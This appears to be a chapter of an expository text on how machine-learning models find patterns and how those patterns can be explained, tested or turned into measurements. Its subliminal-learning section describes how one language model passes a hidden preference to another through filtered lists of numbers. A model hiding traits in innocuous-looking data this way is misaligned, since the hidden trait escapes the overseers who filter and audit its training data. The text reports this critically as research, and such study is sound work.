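A diagnostic model may be able to detect race without using it, so the signal may not do harm. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites evidence that models trained to detect a single disease hold about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs. But *Drop the shortcuts* reports that models can use demographic features as shortcuts, which can make them less accurate for some groups than for others.

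### Pain that the X-ray grade does not explain

Doctors grade arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or it might be damage inside the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Developers usually train such a network to reproduce the radiologist's grade, so it can learn only what radiologists already look for. Pierson and colleagues trained theirs to predict the pain that patients reported. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade removed 9% of the racial gap in pain, while comparing patients with the same network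 prediction removed 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade left out, but the researchers couldn't reduce it to a list of new signs for radiologists to look for.

A later study of X-rays from the same project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, is a reason for caution. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Brandon Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. No one expects eating beans to change how a knee looks on an X-ray. The networks were using other differences between patients and between clinics, which the researchers couldn't simply remove from the images.

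The same could happen with pain, because networks can detect race from X-rays. A network that had learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them would shrink the unexplained gap without detecting any damage. The 43% is convincing only if the predictions also track pain among patients of the same race at the same clinic. Comparing a patient's two knees would be an even better test, because race, clinic and diet are the same for both.

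### A preference passed on in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a language model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers. They told one model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and used the rest to train a "student", a copy of the original model that had not been given the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

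The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers affect a student because it starts from the same weights as the teacher, not because they contain a message about owls that a skilled enough reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter.

As a simplification, suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's trait is a small change $\Delta$ in them. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivity to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is $\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, which is never negative.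 So imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. But the theorem covers only a small step and doesn't determine which traits will transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two follow-up findings that locate the signal more precisely. The first is that transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers, and it mostly stops if training skips those positions. The second is that telling a teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal representation, and the student learns to add a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) takes its title from this mechanism.

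It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when a student names owls, it may have picked up the teacher's liking for them or just the concept of an owl, and experiments with teachers that like owls can't distinguish the two. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer within groups of similar ones, so a student may also end up with a different favourite colour from its teacher's.

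Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computing resources in training by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can have. In their experiments with small open models, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the standing instructions that preceded each question. One student went from naming the wolf 9% of the time to 50% when these instructions were the same in training and testing, but reached only 13% when the researchers left them out of the test.

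They make a good case that subliminal learning is an unreliable channel in the models they tested, but calling it an artefact of LoRA in general probably goes too far. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service adjusts the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Neither LoRA nor shared starting weights fully explains that result.

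### A relationship that fits in one sentence

A pattern can go unnoticed even if it is easy to state. In August 2026 Ai2, an AI research institute in Seattle, announced a finding about lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of breast cancers in the United States. The finding came from its system AutoDiscovery, which uses language models to propose hypotheses about a data set, write code to test them and interpret the results. Doctors had considered lobular carcinoma a poor candidate for immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour. AutoDiscovery found that two genes involved in restraining immune cells, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal tumours. Some existing immunotherapy drugs target this restraint.

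In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues describe how the system used a measure of surprise to choose what to report. Before each test, the system prompts a language model many times to rate the hypothesis on a five-step scale from definitely false (0) to definitely true (1). It repeats this after the test, and the surprise is the change in the average rating. If the average rises from 0.4 to 0.7, for instance, the surprise is 0.3.

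AutoDiscovery first tested 100 hypotheses on data from 1,097 patients without human guidance, and the researchers considered none of the results clinically useful. A cancer doctor then spent about four hours writing short comments on 26 of the results. Using these comments, the system tested 500 more hypotheses. The one about the two genes was the third most surprising of those it found support for.

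Readers can understand this result without a heat map. Anyone with the data can compare the two genes in the two kinds of tumour, so the result can serve as a stated reason as soon as someone writes it down. People had missed it because there were too many possible comparisons to try, not because it was hard to understand or had no name.

It is unclear how far people had missed this finding, though. The judgment that it was surprising came from a language model, and other researchers had already published similar findings. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) reported immune differences between the two cancers using the same data set. Yee, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive Lobular Carcinoma Has Higher Immune Response Than Invasive Ductal Carcinoma*, did so again for the most common subtype. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge such earlier work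 and argue that they extend it to all subtypes and confirm it in tissue.

The evidence for this claim is thin in places. In a second data set, METABRIC, Majumder and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction for both genes. For PDCD1, the medians were 5.54 and 5.48 (p = 0.034), and they had only 74 lobular tumours. Yee and colleagues had compared a larger selection of METABRIC patients and found no significant difference in the protein that PDCD1 encodes, which they judged by gene activity. In the laboratory, Majumder and colleagues found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of healthy breast tissue. The hypothesis was about how lobular tumours differ from ductal ones, but they did not compare the two in this experiment. GeekWire reports that the team also cautioned that the results don't prove immunotherapy would work in these patients.

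### When a true pattern gives bad advice

A pattern can be accurate and still be dangerous to act on, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that the team in Pittsburgh wanted to send low-risk patients home, and one of the readable rules its software produced would have included those with asthma. These patients were low-risk because the hospital's policy was to put them in intensive care, and following the rule would have removed that care.

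The team had also trained neural networks, which made more accurate predictions. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by inspecting them.

The wolf classifier that relied on snow failed in a simpler way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it to fail by choosing twenty training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed the model's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and ten trusted the model. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture the model had relied on, only three still did.

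One photograph of a husky in the snow is enough to reveal this model's flaw, but predictions based on the asthma pattern would stay correct as long as the hospital did not act on the pattern.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Both of those artefacts involve things that people can recognise. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks also use predictive features that people can't see at all. They wanted to explain *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They proposed that the small changes alter features that really do predict the category, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

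Their definitions make this precise. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature for image $x$. The feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if this remains true when an opponent may make the worst possible small change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

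A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a model from using such features.

To show that such relationships exist, Ilyas and colleagues took small colour pictures of ten kinds of object and altered each one imperceptibly until a network assigned it to a different category. They then labelled each picture with that wrong category, so one that looked like a dog to any person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network was right 63% of the time. If the imperceptible changes had been meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10%.

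In a stricter version, the researchers always replaced a category with the next one on the list, so the visible content of each picture consistently suggested the wrong answer. The new network still got 44% right. It can only have learned to do this from changes to the pictures that people don't see.

The experiment is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show how widely such features are useful. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of images. So their usefulness may depend partly on the kind of network.

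In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the features may be predictive but asks whether they belong to the objects in the pictures or are artefacts of how networks process images. He compares them to lens flares. A flare isn't part of the scene, but it depends on where the light comes from, so someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner concludes that researchers need to understand how networks produce such artefacts before they can decide which to discard and which to use.

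Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray department, and these machines leave recognisable traces in the image. The traces predict serious illness wherever hospitals work this way. A model that only has to estimate who is most ill can legitimately use them as evidence until the hospital buys different machines, but they are an artefact for a model that has to find disease in the lung.

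Whether a feature is real or an artefact depends on what the model is supposed to predict and what people will do with the prediction, so Buckner is right that nobody can tell by examining the feature alone. The asthma pattern, for example, would have worked well for estimating next month's deaths under the existing policy.

### Testing for artefacts

The most common test is to try the model at a new site. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that a pattern found in one group of patients may not hold in wider populations. Testing at a new site can expose this, as it did for race in heart ultrasound. But success at a second hospital doesn't rule out an artefact that both hospitals share. The asthma pattern, for example, would probably pass at any hospital that gives asthma patients extra care. A drop in performance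 doesn't prove the relationship is false either, because the new site may have worse cameras or different patients.

Researchers can also intervene by changing the input or the world. If they paint out the snow and the answer changes from wolf to husky, the model was relying on snow. This shows what the model uses, but not whether the relationship is sound. Intervening is also hard when the feature has no name, as in the particle physics experiments, and a change that removes the feature may remove many other things too.

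Treatment decisions depend on what happens when doctors intervene, which an experiment can test. A trial of immunotherapy in lobular breast cancer would show whether those patients benefit, regardless of whether the gene finding held up. Testing the asthma pattern this way would mean sending high-risk patients home and seeing who died, which no hospital could do. Researchers also can't assign people a race or a sex at random to see how their X-rays change. Even a successful trial shows only that a treatment works in patients like those who took part, and it may not show why.

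The remaining test is to record a model's predictions, wait, and compare them with what happens. Because the outcome comes later, it can't have influenced the input. Poplin and colleagues used such outcomes when they predicted from retinal photographs who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. The AUROC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator, though there were only 150 events among the test patients. But age alone gave 0.66, and the network could estimate age from the photograph, so it may have learned little about cardiovascular risk beyond the fact that it rises with age.

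Waiting longer also exposes patterns that depend on a temporary practice, such as the way a hospital's software logs refills. It won't expose an artefact whose cause stays the same, and it can make a real relationship look false. For example, if doctors start to treat the patients a model flags, and the treatment works, the model's predictions will look worse every year.

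## Restating a pattern in measurable terms

A doctor can measure the length of the vessels in a retina without using the network that first drew attention to it. When someone has turned a learned pattern into a measurement like this, it can be stated as a reason for a decision. The most common tools for explaining models divide the credit for a decision among the inputs, without turning the pattern into a measurement.

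### Dividing the credit among inputs

The best-known method of feature attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide what they earn together when some contribute more than others. He imagined the players joining one at a time and gave each player the average change in the total when they joined, taken over every possible order. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining models, treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

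Suppose a model has $n$ inputs, and call the whole set $N$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the values from the case in question and the others vary as they do in some reference population, known as the baseline. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

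The term in square brackets is the change in the average output when the value of $j$ becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

This works well for the eighty cues for ketoacidosis because their weights of evidence are additive. Each cue's Shapley value is its weight of evidence minus that cue's average weight in the baseline, regardless of the order in which the cues are added.

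It works badly when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose patients recover only if they take exactly one of two drugs, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. It outputs 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. In the baseline, a fair coin toss for each drug decides whether a patient takes it, so the average output is 0.5.

A patient who took only the first drug is written (1,0). Learning that they took the first drug leaves the average at 0.5, because they may or may not have taken the second. Learning also that they didn't take the second raises it to 1. The first drug therefore adds 0 if it comes first in the order and 0.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the mean of these, 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 to the second drug, which the patient didn't take.

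| Drugs taken | Output | Credit for first input | Credit for second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only (1,0) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second only (0,1) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both (1,1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither (0,0) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The baseline of 0.5 plus the two credits equals the output in every row, but the rule, "either but not both", doesn't appear anywhere. Someone could work it out from all four rows, but an explanation of one decision includes only one.

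A single row can also fit a different rule. Suppose a second model starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 if the patient took the first drug, and subtracts 0.5 if the patient took the second. For the patient who took only the first drug, it gives the same output and the same two credits as the "either but not both" model. If that patient switched to the second drug, the output would stay at 1 in the "either but not both" model but fall to 0 in the second model. A doctor with only the credits couldn't tell whether to allow the switch.

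Crediting groups of inputs helps somewhat. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes grouped attributions instead. In the drug example, the pair would get +0.5 for the patient who took only the first drug. This correctly shows that the two drugs belong together, but not how they combine.

### Where a model is sensitive, and to what

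For images, attribution usually takes the form of a heat map. One common kind colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output. As Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, these maps often give too little information. If the map for a cat detector highlights the whiskers, viewers still don't know whether longer, shorter or less even whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog.

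They tested the method on age, a feature everyone understands. They trained a model to estimate age from photographs of faces and made a heat map for one face. The map highlighted almost everything, because nearly every part of a face changes with age, but it didn't identify wrinkles or grey hair as signs of age. The map for the wolf classifier was more useful because viewers could see at once that the highlighted area was snow.

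### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that popular attribution methods can't be trusted even for practical questions that don't require knowing the rule, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the credits always add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline average. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

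Completeness requires the credits given to a model's inputs to add up to the difference between its score and the average score. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5. Income must then receive a credit of +0.1, so the credit doesn't show whether a small pay rise would raise or lower the applicant's score.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone wants to use attributions to tell apart two ways a model might behave near a particular case, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Let *specificity* be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model that behaves that way. For any complete and linear method, and any way of interpreting its results,

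$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so nobody can guarantee a better result by using the attributions than by guessing.

The proof shows that for any credit and any behaviour near the case, some model has both. We can keep the model the same near the case and change it further away until the baseline average produces the desired credit. The baseline must include cases outside the immediate neighbourhood, and the type of model must be flexible enough to fit functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks normally meet these conditions. Attribution works for models that are linear throughout, which do not meet them.

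The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and models trained in practice might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but this result matters less because the researchers treated single pixels as the features, and few people want to know the effect of one pixel.

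The theorem undermines conclusions that researchers have already drawn. For example, one team concluded from Shapley values near zero that some entry requirements for clinical trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

An alternative is to ask a precise question and run the model many times. Anyone who wants to know the effect of a pay rise can change the income, leave everything else alone, and see how the score changes. This is reliable, but it requires a property that people can name and change. When nobody knows which property matters, researchers have to look for it inside the model.

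### From a blood test to the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) restates a pattern in a model's internal representation as a short list of measurements. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the insides of AI models, did the study with Prima Mente, the company that built the model.

The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA and its *methylation*, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many from dying cells. Pleiades converts each fragment into a list of numbers, and a second network combines the lists to predict whether the person has Alzheimer's disease. The second network was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

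The researchers first used *probes*, small models trained to predict a known property of a fragment from Pleiades' internal representation. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less well. So the representation contained information about length, but the probes couldn't show that the disease prediction depended on it.

To find out what it did depend on, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*. The autoencoder that looked for unusual particle collisions squeezed each record into a few numbers. A sparse autoencoder usually does the opposite and spreads a representation over a larger set of features, but allows only a few of them to be active at once. If $h$ is the original representation, the features $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ are

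$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights $W$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert \hat h-h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses this form to look for recurring patterns in the reasoning of language models. Goodfire's version fixes the average number of active features instead of penalizing them.

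Sparsity matters because a single number in a network's representation often helps encode several unrelated properties. When only a few features can be active for each fragment, each feature is more likely to correspond to one recognisable property. Researchers can then examine the fragments that activate it and work out what they have in common. The resulting list of features isn't definitive, though. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders often learn different features when they start training from different random numbers.

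Goodfire next used gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the disease prediction. This is feature attribution again, but applied to features inside the model instead of individual letters of DNA. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Others were already using fragment length to look for cancer, but nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

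Length also has a known biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with 147 letters around each core, or 167 counting the stretch that links it to the next. When the researchers plotted the representations of fragments, the lengths formed a U-shaped curve, and they concluded that Pleiades may represent these important lengths with special precision. This evidence is hard to assess because the researchers describe the curvature near 167 letters as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

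The last step was to build a *proxy model*, a simple, readable model used to test whether a suspected pattern can account for a complex model's success. The researchers took seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave them 2,478 candidates. They repeated their selection procedure on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the eleven measures that it chose at least 90 times. The proxy multiplies each of these by a weight and adds the results, so a laboratory could calculate it without Pleiades.

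The researchers then tested the proxy on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to two rival signals, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
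| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than either alternative, but the intervals overlap a lot. In a group this small, a few people can greatly change an AUROC. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08, so three such patients could account for the whole difference between length and methylation.

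The combined model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and not common to all diseases that damage the brain. That may be right, but the model would also score near chance if it transferred badly to the new data.

Goodfire acknowledges that the groups were small and came from a limited population. It also says that fragment length might be related to how researchers collected the data and not to the disease. For instance, patients' blood might have been stored longer than healthy volunteers' blood. Researchers would need laboratory experiments to rule this out and to learn why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments.

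Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result, because it helps them promote Goodfire's tools as a source of discoveries and Prima Mente's model as a source of blood tests. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is already using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom and also hopes to design treatments. The finding may still be right, but these interests are another reason to wait for the larger studies that the companies say are under way.

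### Why an accurate proxy may not be faithful

Even if larger studies confirm that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, they won't show that Pleiades uses fragment length to predict it. The proxy could predict the disease accurately without faithfully explaining how Pleiades does.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each is right about 20 of 25 people, they may be wrong about the same five or give different answers for as many as ten. They can also agree about everyone for different reasons. If DNA fragments in patients were both shorter and less methylated, one model could use length and the other methylation, and their predictions might be identical until the models were tested on a patient in whom only one of these had changed.

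The text of Goodfire's study does not report how often the proxy and Pleiades agree. The proxy also seems to have been trained on the patients' diagnoses rather than on Pleiades' predictions, so nothing in its training would have encouraged it to make the same mistakes as Pleiades. The analysis of the nine features is better evidence that Pleiades depends on length, but it only shows that the features track length closely. They may also carry information about something else that varies with length.

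Researchers could test this further by comparing the two models person by person, especially where Pleiades is wrong. They could also remove the information about length from the representation and see whether the predictions get much worse. Chang and colleagues did something similar with mass in particle physics.

How much this matters depends on what people want to do. A laboratory that wants a cheap blood test can evaluate the eleven measures without considering Pleiades. But a regulator deciding whether to approve Pleiades can't rely on the proxy, because Pleiades may have a flaw that the proxy lacks.

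### Asking people to name the difference

Fragment length was already a standard measurement, so the researchers only had to recognise it. Ludwig and Mullainathan faced a harder problem. They trained a network on mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict which defendants a judge would keep in jail until trial. The network modelled judges' decisions rather than how dangerous the defendants were.

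The network reached an AUROC of 0.625 from the photograph alone. A model that also used the criminal charge, past convictions, age and sex reached 0.780. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predictions from the photograph alone 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

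The researchers checked whether the network's predictions reflected only what people already knew. They combined the defendants' sex, age, race and skin tone with ratings of four traits that psychologists had studied, such as trustworthiness. They also included guesses by members of the public about whom the judge had jailed. Together these explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

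To find out what else mattered, the researchers altered faces. They first trained a pair of networks to produce realistic artificial photographs. One network generates faces while the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A program then gradually changed an artificial face to raise the predicted chance of jail, while keeping the face realistic. In one example, the prediction rose from 13% to 41%. When the researchers tried this kind of alteration without requiring realism, the result no longer looked like a face.

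The altered pairs differ only in what changes the prediction. This makes the relevant difference much easier to notice than it would be between two real photographs, which differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's decision.

The researchers tested the procedure on age first. People who saw pairs of faces altered to look younger or older picked the older one 97.8% of the time, although nobody had told them what to look for. Of their descriptions of the difference, 81.5% mentioned age or hair colour.

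Another 54 people then saw pairs of photographs altered to change the predicted chance of jail. They guessed which person in each pair was more likely to be jailed and learned the right answer each time. Their accuracy reached 67% after 30 pairs, compared with 51.4% when people guess from real photographs. Nearly 40% of the participants then mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to others because researchers who examine such pictures themselves may project their own ideas onto them. Agreement among strangers reduces this risk, but strangers can share a mistaken impression. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore had 343 other people rate more than 32,000 of the real photographs for grooming on a nine-point scale, and compared the ratings with the network's predictions. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for defendants whom people rated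 as better groomed, as the name implied.

They then repeated the procedure to look for a second feature. They trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it could not use either feature to tell them apart. This time, about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was. Defendants with fuller faces were less likely to be jailed.

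The two names cover only a small part of what the network had learned.

| Ratings and other information used | Variation explained in the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both | 6.0% |
| Both, plus everything already known | 27% |

Imprecise ratings explain only a little of the gap. Two people's ratings of the same photograph for grooming had a correlation of only 0.14. Each test photograph's score was an average of about eleven ratings, which by a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.64. Perfect ratings might therefore raise the share for grooming from 2.5% to about 4%. Some of the unexplained variation may also be error in the network's predictions that is unrelated to judges.

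A comparison with the judges' actual decisions avoids that last problem. The network's prediction explains 3.3% of the variation in those decisions, and the two named features together explain 0.6%. Ludwig and Mullainathan say they could repeat the procedure to find more features, but they don't know how many rounds would be possible. Each round has to match defendants on everything already named, which gets harder as the list grows.

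They also asked whether people who work in the courts already knew about these features. Fifteen staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how judges decide, and the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After seeing photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. So practitioners had at least some idea that grooming might matter, and "heavy-faced" is more likely to be new.

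The researchers strengthened the study by setting aside 19,009 cases and not analyzing them until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings held up on these cases.

It is less certain that grooming or a full face causes judges to release people, since either could be correlated with something else the judge notices in court. In an experiment, members of the public played the judge and saw photographs that researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to jail people whose faces looked less well-groomed or less heavy. This is good evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, though the participants weren't judges.

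Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the method also can't produce a concept that nobody has yet, because people have to name the differences. It can't reveal a feature that the face generator is unable to draw, either. It is best at finding features that people could easily have described but hadn't thought to look for.

### Proposing descriptions automatically

A language model can take over naming the patterns when the data are text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes a method called HypotheSAEs and tests it on headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches. The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article and recorded which got more clicks.

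The method first summarises each text as a list of numbers, which a sparse autoencoder splits into features. A statistical procedure then picks the features that best predict the outcome, in this case clicks. Next, a language model compares texts that activate a chosen feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly and proposes a description of the difference, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". The researchers generate several descriptions and keep the one that best matches the feature when a second language model applies it to other texts.

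Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power this last step can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, on a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1. Let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. Then

$$S(\hat Z)\ge S(Z)-\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\,\Pr[\hat Z=0])}$$

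Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description. Suppose the feature and the description each apply to a tenth of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then $\delta$ is about 0.11. If the feature separates headlines by 0.30, the description must separate them by at least 0.19. This guarantee covers one feature and its description, not everything the original model uses.

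The method proposed 20 descriptions for each of the three kinds of text. On texts the researchers had held back, 45 of the 60 descriptions were statistically significant predictors after controlling for the others in the same set, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock attracted more clicks, and those with a question for the reader attracted fewer.

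As with the eighty cues, each of the 15 significant descriptions for headlines was weak on its own, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. All 20 descriptions together reached 0.69.

HypotheSAEs can add to the findings of careful earlier work. An established study of speeches in the United States Congress listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republicans from Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 descriptions from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the descriptions still helped after controlling for the phrases. Running HypotheSAEs on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the most expensive rival method took 15 hours and cost about $70.

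These results depend on a language model to label which texts fit each description, and its labels may be wrong. The random choice of headline also shows only that the headline as a whole affected clicks. Two headlines for the same article can differ in several ways, so an experiment would have to change only the named feature to show that it was responsible.

Later work has adapted the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for background information that researchers specify, such as the policy area of a speech. Without this adjustment, a feature that points one way in one area and the opposite way in another may cancel out in the total. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that researchers who generate hypotheses on a large scale should also test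 them on that scale.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several other comparisons. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing results mostly come from tasks where researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change, and where simpler tools exist. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. The Alzheimer's study partly supports this. The probes could test for fragment length only because the researchers had listed it, whereas the sparse autoencoder didn't need a list.

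People may not be able to describe a feature found this way. In HypotheSAEs, such a feature would have a low matching score even for its best description. We can't tell from the score alone whether no good description exists or the language model failed to find one.

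## Teaching a pattern by example or with a new word

Even if no existing words fit a pattern, people may be able to learn it from examples. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex for egg producers, learned their skill this way. Hatcheries want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only about a month after hatching. The sexer presses open the chick's vent and looks at a bump the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide.

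For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional chick sexers. The sexers estimated that they needed about 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best accuracy, which averaged 99.4% at nearly 1,000 birds an hour. They had learned by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

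### A minute of instruction

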